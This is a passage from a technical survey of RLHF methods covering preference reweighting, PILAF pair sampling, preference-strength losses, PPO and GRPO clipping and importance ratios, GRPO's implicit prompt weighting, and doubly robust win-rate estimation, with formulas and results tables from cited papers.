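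The appendix also reports two-stage runs with less flattening and without relative weights. The win rate was 74.3% at η = 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, compared with 64.4% for PPO. At η = 0.03, a combined log-ratio of −100 gives a weight of 0.05, so the effect of the weighting is no longer negligible. If the weighting caused the gain, making it 30 times as strong on the log scale should have changed the win rate in some consistent way. But these are single runs, so they can't rule out a modest effect.

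A second set of runs separates some of the other changes. Each row is again one run with Pythia 1B on summaries.

| Training | Win rate | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% | −8.62 |
| PPO with value function and optimizer reset | 60.0% | −8.41 |
| PPO with moved KL anchor | 67.5% | −7.71 |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% | −7.56 |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% | −7.28 |

Two stages gain 9.0 points over PPO, and moving the anchor while keeping the original reward model accounts for 7.9 of them. The remaining 1.1 points are well within the noise, since the single-run PPO baseline scores 59.6% here and 64.4% in the comparison of flattening exponents. Three stages beat the moved anchor by 4.2 points.

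Moving the anchor helped here, unlike in the three-length example, so the original reward model was probably still a useful guide when ordinary PPO stopped improving. Ackermann and colleagues tried lowering β instead, which raised PPO's gold score, but no value they tried let PPO match the full method.

That comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because the full method also trains a new reward model at each stage. Retraining could help even with equal weights. Two reward models trained on the same pairs in a different random order make partly different mistakes. Training has already pushed the policy toward responses that the first model overrates, and a new model is less likely to overrate them. The missing control is a run with η = 0 that keeps the retraining, the resets and the moved anchor. Without it, the best evidence for the weights is the toy problem, where the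 weights were exact and the reward model was clearly too small.

### Sampling pairs to match the policy gradient

A developer who can pay for new labels can choose which pairs to collect instead of reweighting old ones. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) chooses pairs so that fitting the reward model to them also moves the policy in the direction that raises its true objective.

Let Δ be the learned margin between two responses and Δ* the true one. The gradient of the true objective depends on Δ* − Δ, averaged over pairs from the current policy. The logistic loss contains σ(Δ*) − σ(Δ) instead, which for similar margins is approximately

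σ(Δ) σ(−Δ) (Δ* − Δ).

The factor σ(Δ)σ(−Δ) is 0.25 when the reward model scores two responses equally and 0.018 when their scores differ by 4. Ordinary reward fitting therefore does little to correct errors on pairs with a large score difference, even though these pairs count fully in the policy's objective.

Feng and colleagues compensate by collecting more pairs with large reward differences. They draw both responses in some pairs from the policy π_θ. In the others, they draw one response from a distribution proportional to π_θ e^r and the other from one proportional to π_θ e^(−r), where r is the learned reward. Together with a weight for each prompt, this makes the frequency of a pair proportional to π_θ(y₁)π_θ(y₂) / (σ(Δ)σ(−Δ)), where Δ is the difference in learned reward, and so cancels the unwanted factor σ(Δ)σ(−Δ). Relative to pairs with equal rewards, pairs with a difference of 2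 are 2.4 times as common as they would be under ordinary sampling, and pairs with a difference of 4 are 14 times as common.

Weighting ordinary on-policy pairs by 1 / (σ(Δ)σ(−Δ)) would give the same gradient on average, but it would magnify the noise in the few labels available for lopsided pairs. PILAF instead collects more labels for those pairs.

The practical version drops the prompt weight and draws half the pairs by ordinary sampling. For the other half, it approximates the two modified distributions by moving the policy's scores at each token slightly away from the reference policy's for one response and slightly toward them for the other. This takes about 1.5 times as much computation per pair as ordinary sampling.

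Feng and colleagues tested this version with DPO on Llama-3.1-8B, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. Iterative training collects a large batch of pairs and then trains on it, while online training collects new pairs at every step. The objective in the table is the reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence, and higher is better.

| Source of each pair | Iterative: reward | KL | Objective | Online: reward | KL | Objective |
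|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of eight | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
| Current and reference policy | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

In the iterative runs, PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. In the online runs, its reward was only 0.08 higher than with ordinary sampling, so nearly all the improvement in the objective came from staying closer to the reference policy. When training started from an overfitted policy, PILAF had both a higher reward than ordinary sampling (−3.54 vs. −3.95) and a lower KL (26.5 vs. 39.9).

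Feng and colleagues offer only theory for training a separate reward model and then running PPO. Their theory assumes that the policy step finds the exact optimum for each reward model. PPO usually stops well short of that optimum, so the DPO results may not apply in this setting.

### Weights for the strength of a preference

Some datasets record how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one. The scaled Bradley–Terry loss in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) multiplies each pair's loss by this preference strength, from 1 for a slight preference to 3 for a strong one. The older margin loss subtracts the strength from the reward difference inside the logistic function, so a stronger preference requires a larger reward difference to reach the same loss.

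The two losses produce very different gradients on pairs the model has already learned. If the model ranks a strong preference correctly with a reward difference of 3, the gradient factor is 0.50 with the margin loss and 0.14 with the scaled loss. If it ranks the pair wrongly by the same amount, the factors are 1.00 and 2.86. *HelpSteer2-Preference* argues that the margin loss can therefore disturb predictions that are already correct. It also suggests that scaling makes training more robust to annotation errors, which are more common among slight preferences.

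Weighting examples by preference strength can change the reward model's optimum, because the strength may depend on which response won. Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A, with an average strength of 2.5, and the others prefer B, with an average strength of 1.5. Weighting raises the odds of A over B from 1.5 to 2.5 and the fitted reward margin from 0.41 to 0.92. The reward then reflects how much raters care as well as how many agree. The developer may want this, but the margin no longer equals the log-odds that a rater prefers A, and the policy will favor A more strongly at the same β.

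The evidence on which loss works better is mixed. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used the scaled loss for its 70-billion-parameter reward models because the earlier HelpSteer2 work had found it better than both the ordinary and the margin loss. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the scaled and margin losses on three smaller models and two datasets. The scaled loss had the higher average in five of six cases on RewardBench, but in only two of six on RM-Bench. The paper's main comparison has no run with the ordinary loss, so it doesn't show whether either loss improves on it.

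Afsharrad and colleagues propose learning which reward differences each strength label represents, instead of setting a weight for each label. Their model divides the possible reward differences into intervals, one for each label from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", and learns the boundaries together with the rewards. The version with symmetric boundaries had the best average in seven of the twelve comparisons.

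On RewardBench, that version also made fewer errors than a Llama model trained with the ordinary loss (282 compared with 433), and the average margin of its errors was smaller (0.5 compared with 3.8). A policy amplifies large errors most, so the smaller margin could matter for on-policy training. But dividing every reward by the same number would also shrink this margin, and a proportionally smaller β would restore the errors' effect on the policy. A fair comparison would put both reward models on the same scale or train a policy with each.

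### Labelling new responses without people

Another option is to train the reward model on the policy's new responses, using automatically generated labels. RLP-SPG samples ten responses to a prompt and groups those with the same meaning. It takes the chosen response from the largest group and the rejected one from another. This assumes that the policy's most common answer is the better one, and the assumption fails if the policy has already learned to exploit the reward model. In tests by Ackermann and colleagues, RLP-SPG did worse than PPO in three of four settings.

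*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAVE, in which the reward model labels the policy's responses itself. An output added to the reward model predicts the average score of the policy's responses to each prompt. Responses that score above this average by more than a threshold become positive examples, those that score below it by more than the threshold become negative examples, and the rest get a weight of zero. The threshold falls during training, so more responses count later. The reward model trains on these examples, and the policy then trains on the updated scores.

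With SAVE, the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. Policies trained with the improved model won 54.2% of length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, up from 51.7%, and 33.9% on Arena-Hard-v2.0, up from 30.2%.

Wang, Wu and colleagues argue that the policy supplies useful training data because it produces responses that the reward model scores incorrectly. But the reward model's scores determine the labels, so the labels can't show that it has overrated a response. If the reward model gives apologies high scores, they become positive examples, and training raises their scores further. Correcting that error requires a label from another source, such as a human comparison between an apology and a useful answer.

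## Probability ratios and clipping in the policy update

After the reward model scores the responses, the policy update applies another weight. Generating text is slow, so developers usually sample a large batch, split it into minibatches and update the policy on each one. After the first update, the responses are off-policy. The training code therefore multiplies each token's gradient by a probability ratio, an importance weight, and sets some gradients to zero to keep the policy from moving too far. In most experiments so far, training worked without the importance weight but failed without a limit on how far the policy could move.

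### The gradient of the clipped objective

Let π_old be the policy that generated the batch. The ratio for the token at position t is

ρ_t = π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_old(y_t | x, y_<t).

PPO, which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced, maximizes the average over tokens of

min(ρ A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where A is the token's advantage and clip replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of the range.

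If A is positive, this expression equals A · min(ρ, 1 + ε). It rises with ρ up to 1 + ε and is constant beyond that, so its gradient there is zero. If A is negative, the expression equals A · max(ρ, 1 − ε), and the gradient is zero when ρ is below 1 − ε. Everywhere else the gradient is A∇ρ, and ∇ρ = ρ ∇log π_θ. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, combine these cases into a product of four factors:

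clip indicator × A × ρ × ∇log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t).

The last factor is called the score. The clip indicator is 0 in the two cases with zero gradient and 1 otherwise.

Suppose ρ = 1.5 and ε = 0.2. With an advantage of +1, the objective is min(1.5, 1.2) = 1.2, a constant, so the token contributes no gradient. With an advantage of −1, the objective is min(−1.5, −1.2) = −1.5, and the token keeps its full weight of 1.5. The token has already become more likely, so clipping stops the update from raising its probability further when the advantage is positive but still lets the update lower it when the advantage is negative.

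| Ratio | Weight if the advantage is positive | Weight if the advantage is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

A plain cap at 1.2 would give a weight of 1.2 in all four cells of the last two rows. PPO's rule is stricter than this cap for positive advantages and looser for negative ones. *ReSPO* (2026) criticizes the pattern for negative advantages, in which the weight vanishes at low ratios and grows without bound at high ones.

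Clipping creates only a soft trust region. It stops a token's own loss term from pushing its ratio further, but gradients from other tokens can still move the ratio because all tokens share the same parameters. Even a strict limit on every token's ratio would let the policy change a lot over a long sequence. *EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if every ratio stayed between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, the KL divergence from π_old would be at most about ε²/2 per token. At ε = 0.2, that is 0.02 nats per token, which can add up to 20 nats over 1,000 tokens.

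### Removing the correction or the limit

The ratio has two jobs in this gradient. As a multiplier, it corrects for the fact that the responses came from π_old. Through the clip indicator, it limits how far the policy moves. Setting the multiplier to 1 adds a bias of

E_old[(1 − ρ) A ∇log π_θ],

which is zero for fresh responses and grows as the policy changes. It also removes the variance that large ratios cause. But even with the multiplier in place, the PPO gradient is biased, because clipping discards part of it.

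Zhang, Kim and colleagues tested the two jobs separately on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. A program can check the answers, so there is no reward model. The main algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which uses PPO's objective but replaces the value function with a comparison inside a group of responses to the same prompt. The advantage of response i is

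A_i = (R_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

and every token in the response gets this same advantage.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with eight responses per prompt and two updates per batch. Removing the correction hardly affected stability and lowered the reward slightly. Removing clipping while keeping the correction made training unstable, even though clipping can affect only the second update on each batch.

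Removing the correction was also harmless in three variants of GRPO. One of them, Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide the advantage by the standard deviation, was an exception to the finding about clipping because it stayed stable without it. After 300 steps, its reward was 0.74 in the full version, 0.71 without the correction and 0.73 without clipping. Zhang, Kim and colleagues attribute this stability to smaller updates, and leave open whether it would last in a longer run. An objective with neither the ratio nor clipping collapsed after 120 to 180 steps in both of their runs, unless they added a strong KL penalty.

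GRPO also collapsed when each batch served only one update. In this fully on-policy setting, the ratio is always 1, so clipping never takes effect. Fresh responses make the gradient less biased but don't limit the step size. The reward rose at first, but the policy then drifted far from the reference policy and the reward collapsed. A weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) did not prevent this.

Zhang, Kim and colleagues propose LGPO to replace the missing limit. Without using π_old, it gives a weight of zero to every response whose average log-probability per token is above −0.15, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 86%. It skips these responses because changing a probability p by a small amount δ requires a KL divergence of at least about δ² / (2p(1 − p)), which is about five times as large at p = 0.95 as at p = 0.5. LGPO remained stable in the fully on-policy setting. Skipping the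 same share of responses at random led to collapse within 100 steps, so the benefit doesn't come from training on fewer responses.

LGPO has no correction, yet it also did well with older data. With 16 updates per batch, its final reward was 0.76, compared with 0.66 for GRPO. The two methods also limit the policy differently, so this doesn't show that the correction was harmful. Zhang, Kim and colleagues expect LGPO to get worse if each batch is reused enough, because the bias from leaving out the correction grows.

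*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) compares capping the probability ratio with clipping it. CISPO caps the ratio but never sets a token's gradient to zero, while DAPO clips as PPO does, with a higher upper limit. On Countdown with the same 3-billion-parameter model, CISPO scored 74.3% and DAPO 73.3% with two updates per batch. With 16 updates, CISPO fell to 55.1% and DAPO scored 74.4%. On six mathematics benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter model, however, CISPO and DAPO scored nearly the same with 16 updates, at 35.5% and 36.0%. Under a cap, tokens whose ratios exceed the limit still push the policy further in the same direction, and how much that matters seems to depend on the task.

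### Ratios for tokens, prefixes and whole responses

Even before clipping, the token ratio is a biased correction because it leaves out the ratios of the preceding tokens. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that the exact weight for token t is the cumulative prefix ratio ρ₁ρ₂…ρ_t. The ratios of later tokens average to 1, so including them adds variance without removing bias.

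If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product of the ratios is about 21,000, while their geometric mean is 1.01. The table's weight values come from this example. Its effective sample sizes are based on the assumption that the token ratios are independent and have a variance of 0.01, so a typical ratio differs from 1 by about 10%.

| Ratio | Weight at token 100 | Weight at token 1,000 | Effective sample at token 100 | Effective sample at token 1,000 | Bias |
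|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 1.01 | 1.01 | 99% | 99% | Ignores the preceding text |
| Prefix | 2.70 | 21,000 | 37% | 0.005% | None, for a suitable advantage |
| Whole response | 21,000 | 21,000 | 0.005% | 0.005% | None |
| Whole response, length-normalized | 1.01 | 1.01 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Removes nearly all of the correction |

The prefix ratio therefore helps most near the beginning of a response. At the last token, it equals the ratio for the whole response.

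To be unbiased, prefix weights also need an advantage that uses only the text so far. GRPO instead gives each token the reward of the complete response, whose ending came from the old policy. Suppose an opening leads to a correct answer 50% of the time under π_old and 90% of the time under the current policy. With prefix weights, the estimated success rate after that opening is still 50%. The whole-response ratio would correct it to 90%, but with much more variance.

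It is harder to say how much error the token ratio causes. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) bounds the difference between the token-weighted and the fully weighted gradient of a response. The bound is proportional to e^S − 1, where S is the sum of |log ρ_t| over the tokens. In the example, e^S − 1 is about 21,000, but the bound describes the worst case. If half the tokens had a ratio of 1.01 and half had 1/1.01, the bound would be just as large even though the product of the ratios would be 1.

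Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) uses the geometric mean of a response's token ratios (the length-normalized ratio) and clips whole responses instead of tokens. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that a token ratio can't correct a distribution because it comes from a single sample of each next token. That isn't quite right, because importance sampling averages over the whole batch and doesn't need several samples in each context. A stronger objection is that token ratios ignore the change in the prefix's probability, and GSPO's ratio doesn't fix this.

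GSPO uses the ratio mainly to limit how far the policy moves. Zheng and colleagues clip its ratio at 1 − 0.0003 and 1 + 0.0004, compared with 1 − 0.2 and 1 + 0.27 for GRPO. In the example with ratios of 1.01, GRPO would clip nothing, while GSPO would clip the whole response if its advantage were positive. For a response of 1,000 tokens, GSPO's range corresponds to a change in the whole response's probability by a factor between 0.74 and 1.49. For 10,000 tokens, the factor can be between 0.05 and 55, so the limit on the whole response's probability is much looser for long responses.

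Because the range is so narrow, most responses that survive clipping have weights very close to 1. This may explain why the learning curves of GSPO with and without the weight mostly overlapped in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025). The test used mathematics problems and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks.

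Zheng and colleagues developed GSPO partly for mixture-of-experts models. In the 48-layer Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, about 10% of the experts active for a given response changed after each update, so token probability ratios could change sharply even when the likelihood of the whole response stayed about the same. GRPO converged normally only when they reused the old policy's choice of experts to compute the ratios. GSPO converged without this step and learned faster, although it clipped about 100 times as many tokens.

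Li, Wu and colleagues compared several kinds of clipping on the same base model, with eight updates per batch. The accuracies are averages over four mathematics benchmarks and three runs.

| Method | Ratio used for clipping | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Token | 28.7% |
| GSPO | Whole response, length-normalized | 32.8% |
| CTPO | Prefix | 34.0% |
| DAPO | Token, with a higher upper limit | 35.5% |
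| EPIC | Prefix, length-normalized | 39.3% |

CTPO, by Zhang, Ye and colleagues, uses the exact prefix ratio as its weight. Its clipping limits widen with the square root of the token's position, because the spread of the log prefix ratio grows at that rate if token ratios are independent. A fixed range would clip late tokens much more often than early ones.

EPIC bases its limits on the quantity r − 1 − log r, where r is the prefix ratio. The average of this quantity over the old policy's responses equals the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over prefixes. The limit grows with prefix length and is looser for text to which the old policy assigned low probability. But EPIC's weight is the geometric mean of the ratios in the prefix, so the correction is not exact, and EPIC uses the prefix mainly to decide what to clip.

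DAPO clips token ratios and still beat GSPO, so the choice between token and response ratios isn't decisive. Li, Wu and colleagues used the baselines' published clipping ranges, which their developers chose for other setups, so some of EPIC's lead could come from better-suited limits. They also picked each run's best checkpoint by its average on the same four benchmarks, which makes the absolute scores somewhat optimistic. Developers use both methods. Li, Wu and colleagues list DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 as using token-level clipping, and Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld as using GSPO.

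### Which tokens clipping removes

Clipping also changes the direction of the update, because it removes some tokens more often than others. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* shows that, after a small update, the variance of a token's ratio is roughly proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the token's old probability. The ratio of a token with p = 0.1 therefore has about nine times the standard deviation of one with p = 0.9. The measured exponent was 1.90 rather than 2. A token with p above 0.83 can't reach a ratio of 1.2, because its new probability would have to exceed 1.

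Unlikely tokens therefore lose their gradient first. They dominate the gradient when there are few updates per batch, but with many updates, clipping removes so many of them that more likely tokens contribute most of the gradient. This may explain why reducing the influence of unlikely tokens worked well in one study, which used two updates per batch, while training only on positions where the model was uncertain worked well in another, which used 16.

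The paper also compares the clipped gradient with an on-policy gradient computed by combining the samples into a single step. The two were similar in size but differed in direction by about 47°, measured as the average angle between the main directions of the gradient matrices in each layer rather than the angle between the complete gradients. Clipping may not account for all of this difference, because the policy also changes between the updates on a batch. Still, a normal gradient size doesn't mean that clipping has left the update unchanged.

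The proposed remedy, ACPO, sorts tokens into five groups by their old probability and gives each group a clipping range of 0.2 plus three times the standard deviation of its ratios. On the six mathematics benchmarks, *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* reports 39.9% for ACPO and 38.7% for DAPO with two updates per batch, and 38.7% for ACPO and 36.0% for DAPO with 16. ACPO's larger gain with 16 updates fits the explanation, since clipping removes more unlikely tokens when each batch is reused more.

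### Different software for sampling and training

The ratio can differ from 1 before the first update. Developers usually generate responses with a fast inference engine and compute gradients with separate training software. Both load the same parameters, but they round numbers differently and add them in a different order, so they give slightly different probabilities.

Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, measured how far probability ratios are from 1 before the policy has changed, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They sampled tokens with the inference engine vLLM in a 16-bit format and recomputed their probabilities with Hugging Face software in 32-bit precision. For 11.5% of the tokens, the ratio differed from 1 by more than 0.05, which is a quarter of a clipping range of 0.2. Running a prompt alone instead of in a batch of 50 changed the most likely token on 1%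 of prompts.

Developers can use the inference engine's probabilities as the denominator of the ratio. The ratio then corrects for the mismatch between the inference engine and the training software, but the mismatch also triggers some of the clipping. More commonly, developers recompute the old probabilities with the training software, which makes the ratio exactly 1 at the first update. The mismatch then no longer triggers clipping, but the gradient is slightly biased because the responses still come from a slightly different distribution. Training that looks fully on-policy can therefore be slightly off-policy, which may have contributed to the collapse of fully on-policy GRPO.

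Zheng and colleagues suggest that GSPO could use the inference engine's probabilities directly, because an average over a whole response is less sensitive to errors in single tokens. But GSPO's clipping range is also much narrower. If the errors that Wu and Xu measured were independent and normally distributed, their standard deviation would be about 0.03 per token. The standard deviation of their average over 1,000 tokens would be about 0.001, more than twice GSPO's upper limit of 0.0004. The mismatch could then cause GSPO to clip many responses at the first update. Training software that also uses 16-bit numbers may agree better with the inference engine, so a developer should measure the mismatch before relying on GSPO to tolerate it.

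### The prompt weight hidden in GRPO

GRPO also weights prompts, through its division by the standard deviation. Suppose k of the G responses to a prompt are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. The standard deviation is then σ = √(k(G − k)) / G. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the update for this prompt, at a ratio of 1, is exactly

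σ (s̄₊ − s̄₋),

where s̄₊ is the average score vector ∇log π_θ of the correct responses and s̄₋ that of the incorrect ones. Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, it is σ² (s̄₊ − s̄₋). Dividing by σ therefore gives the prompt an extra weight of 1/σ. In a large group, this is 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the policy's success rate on the prompt.

This weight is 2 at a success rate of 50% and 4.6 at 5% or 95%, so it gives more influence to very hard and very easy prompts. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO, calls this a difficulty bias. Training without the division raises the average success rate, while GRPO raises the average of 2 arcsin √p. Both quantities increase with p, so a policy that could reach its best success rate on every prompt separately would have the same optimum under either objective. If improving on one prompt makes another worse, the weight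 affects which prompt the policy favors.

In small groups, the weight varies much less than the formula implies. If all the responses are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. In all other groups of eight, σ is at least √7/8, so the weight is at most 3.02. The table compares the weights at different success rates, scaled so that the weight at 50% is 1. The last column is the average of σ divided by the average of σ².

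| Success rate | Large-group weight | Groups of eight with no update | Average weight in groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.67 | 43% | 1.25 |
| 5% | 2.29 | 66% | 1.33 |
| 1% | 5.03 | 92% | 1.41 |

Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to success rates from Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems. They found that dividing by the standard deviation raises extreme prompts' share of the gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%, and that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update. DAPO discards such groups and samples replacements, which avoids wasting part of the batch.

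Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't make the advantages accurate either, as *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows. At a success rate of 5%, the exact normalized advantage of a correct response is √(0.95/0.05), or 4.4. The highest possible value in a group of eight is √7, or 2.6, so GRPO always underestimates the advantage of a correct response at this success rate.

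These numbers make it harder to explain why Dr. GRPO is stable without clipping. Dividing by σ at least doubles every nonzero advantage, but Zhang, Kim and colleagues used AdamW, which largely cancels a uniform change in gradient size. The relative weights in groups of eight differ by at most a factor of 1.5. Running GRPO with its advantages scaled down to Dr. GRPO's average size would help to separate the effect of advantage size from the effect of relative weighting.

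*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* points out that GRPO also implicitly gives less weight to each token in a longer response, because it averages over the tokens in each response. A token in a 100-token wrong answer gets ten times the weight of one in a 1,000-token wrong answer, so training discourages long wrong answers less per token. This may explain some of the growth in response length during reasoning training.

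### Runs with a learned reward model

Nearly all of these experiments used problems with checkable answers. For rewards learned from preference pairs, the most direct evidence is in *Back to Basics* (2024), which tested PPO in ordinary RLHF. Turning off clipping did not meaningfully change learning and, if anything, improved it slightly. Removing the ratio as well, which leaves a plain policy gradient, did no harm.

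So the finding that the correction is dispensable carries over, at least when the policy changes slowly, but the finding that clipping is essential doesn't. *Back to Basics* attributes this to small policy changes, since PPO clipped the loss less than 5% of the time on average for every dataset and base model. The runs without clipping show that PPO didn't need it here, but the low clipping rate would not be convincing evidence by itself. On Countdown, GSPO clipped only 1.6% of the training tokens, and GRPO usually clips far fewer than GSPO, yet GRPO became unstable without clipping.

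The KL penalty may explain part of the difference. RLHF normally includes one, but Zhang, Kim and colleagues left it out of most of their runs. They also found that a strong penalty could stabilize training without clipping. A developer who uses a strong penalty and updates the policy only a few times per batch may therefore not need clipping. But *Back to Basics* offers little evidence about training with 16 updates per batch, very long responses or no KL penalty, conditions that can let the policy move much further from the one that generated the data.

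The source of the reward affects the prompt weight, but not the formulas for the gradient and the prefix ratio or the mismatch between sampling and training software. A reward model gives scores on a continuous scale, so the weight is 1 divided by the standard deviation of those scores, and groups in which every advantage is exactly zero are rare. If four responses score 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03, GRPO gives them the same advantages as responses that score 1, 2, 3 and 4. A difference of 0.01 may be only reward-model error, but after the division it moves the policy as strongly as a difference of 1. Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean without dividing, so it would keep the first group's advantages 100 times smaller than the second's.

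## Doubly robust estimates that combine weights with a preference model

A developer can check whether a new policy is better than the old one by using a fitted preference model's predictions or by reweighting the labels already collected. The model may be wrong, and the weights may be wrong or very uneven. Doubly robust estimation combines the two methods by correcting the model's predictions with its reweighted errors on labelled pairs.

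The method comes from causal inference. To estimate how patients would do if everyone received a treatment, statisticians can predict outcomes from patients' characteristics, or they can weight each treated patient by the inverse of that patient's probability of treatment. A doubly robust estimator combines both and, as *Comment* (2007) defines it, converges to the true value if either the outcome model or the treatment model is correct. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) applied the idea to contextual bandits, in which a system sees a context, takes one action and observes the reward for that action only. A longer version, *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015), adds evidence that the combination gives lower variance and better policies than earlier methods. For a language model, the prompt is the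 context and the response is the action.

### Three estimates of a win rate

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, adapt the method to preference pairs. The reference policy writes two responses y₁ and y₂ to a prompt, and the label z is 1 if y₁ wins and 0 if y₂ wins. Let g(y₁, y₂) be the true probability that y₁ wins and ĝ the preference model's estimate of it. The target is the new policy's win rate against the reference policy,

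V = E[g(y, y′)], with y from π_θ and y′ from π_ref.

The direct estimate samples new responses y from π_θ and uses the model to compare them with the logged ones:

V_direct = ½ E[ĝ(y, y₁) + ĝ(y, y₂)].

The weighted estimate uses only logged responses and labels. With w = π_θ / π_ref,

V_weighted = ½ E[w(y₁) z + w(y₂)(1 − z)].

Only the winner's weight counts in each pair, so this is half the average importance weight of the chosen responses. The doubly robust estimate adds reweighted residuals to the direct one:

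V_DR = V_direct + ½ E[(w(y₁) − w(y₂))(z − ĝ(y₁, y₂))].

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy writes A half the time, the new policy writes it 90% of the time, and raters prefer A to B 70% of the time. Against the reference policy, A is compared with another A half the time and wins half of those comparisons, so its win rate is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.60. B's is 0.40. The new policy's true win rate is therefore 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.58.

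If a preference model gives A a 60% chance of beating B, its estimated win rates are 55% for A and 45% for B, so the direct estimate is 0.54. The importance weights are 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B. A is the chosen response in 60% of pairs, including pairs where both responses are A, so the weighted estimate is ½(0.6 × 1.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.58.

In the doubly robust estimate, pairs with two identical responses add no correction because their weights cancel. The other half of the pairs have an average residual of 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, and half the difference between their two responses' weights is 0.8. The correction is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04, which raises the estimate from 0.54 to 0.58.

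Now suppose the developer wrongly estimates the reference policy at 60% A and 40% B. The weights become 1.5 and 0.25. The weighted estimate falls to 0.50, which would mean the new policy is no better than the old one. The correction shrinks only from 0.04 to 0.031, so the doubly robust estimate is 0.571.

| Estimated reference policy | Model's chance that A beats B | Direct | Weighted | Doubly robust |
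|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 (right) | 60% (wrong) | 0.540 | 0.580 | 0.580 |
| 60/40 (wrong) | 70% (right) | 0.580 | 0.500 | 0.580 |
| 60/40 (wrong) | 60% (wrong) | 0.540 | 0.500 | 0.571 |

If the preference model is right, its residuals average to zero, so it doesn't matter how the developer weights them. If the weights are right, the reweighted residuals measure exactly how far the direct estimate is off. When both are wrong, the remaining bias is a product of the two errors. Writing ŵ for the estimated weights, it is

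½ E[((ŵ(y₁) − w(y₁)) − (ŵ(y₂) − w(y₂))) (g(y₁, y₂) − ĝ(y₁, y₂))].

In the last row, the difference between the two weights is 1.25 when it should be 1.6, and the model's probability is off by 0.1. The bias is therefore ½ × ½ × (−0.35) × 0.1 ≈ −0.009. Halving either error would halve the bias, and halving both would cut it to a quarter.

### The guarantees and their conditions

Xu and colleagues prove that if either the preference model or the reference policy is correct, the mean squared error of the estimate goes to zero as the number of examples, n, grows. If both are only approximately correct, but the product of their errors shrinks faster than 1/√n, the estimate is also efficient, meaning that its mean squared error approaches the lowest that any regular estimator can reach without knowing the two models in advance. For example, errors that each fall as n^(−0.3) have a product that falls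 as n^(−0.6), which is fast enough.

These results require an upper limit on the ratio of the new policy to both the true and the estimated reference policy. The preference model and the estimated reference policy must also be fitted on data other than the pairs being averaged. If the preference model has memorized the labels of those pairs, its residuals are close to zero and the correction disappears. A developer can avoid this by splitting the data into folds and scoring each fold with models fitted on the others. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses this method to correct a model's predictions of human ratings.

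Doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO) trains a policy to maximize its estimated win rate minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy. Assuming the Bradley–Terry model holds, Xu and colleagues bound how far the trained policy's expected reward can fall below the best possible, and derive similar bounds for PPO and DPO. In the table, n is the number of pairs, v measures the complexity of the policy class, and c is a positive constant.

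| Method | Terms from regularization and finite data | Term from wrong models |
|---|---|---|
| DRPO | β + √(v/n) + v/n | Reference error × reward error |
| PPO | β + √(v/n) + v/n | Reward error |
| DPO | e^(−c/β) + √(v/n) / β | Reference error |

If the reward and reference errors both fall as n^(−0.3), halving the PPO term takes ten times as much data, while halving DRPO's product term takes about three times as much. When the Bradley–Terry model does not hold, a bound of the same form as DRPO's still holds for the win rate, with the preference model's error replacing the reward error.

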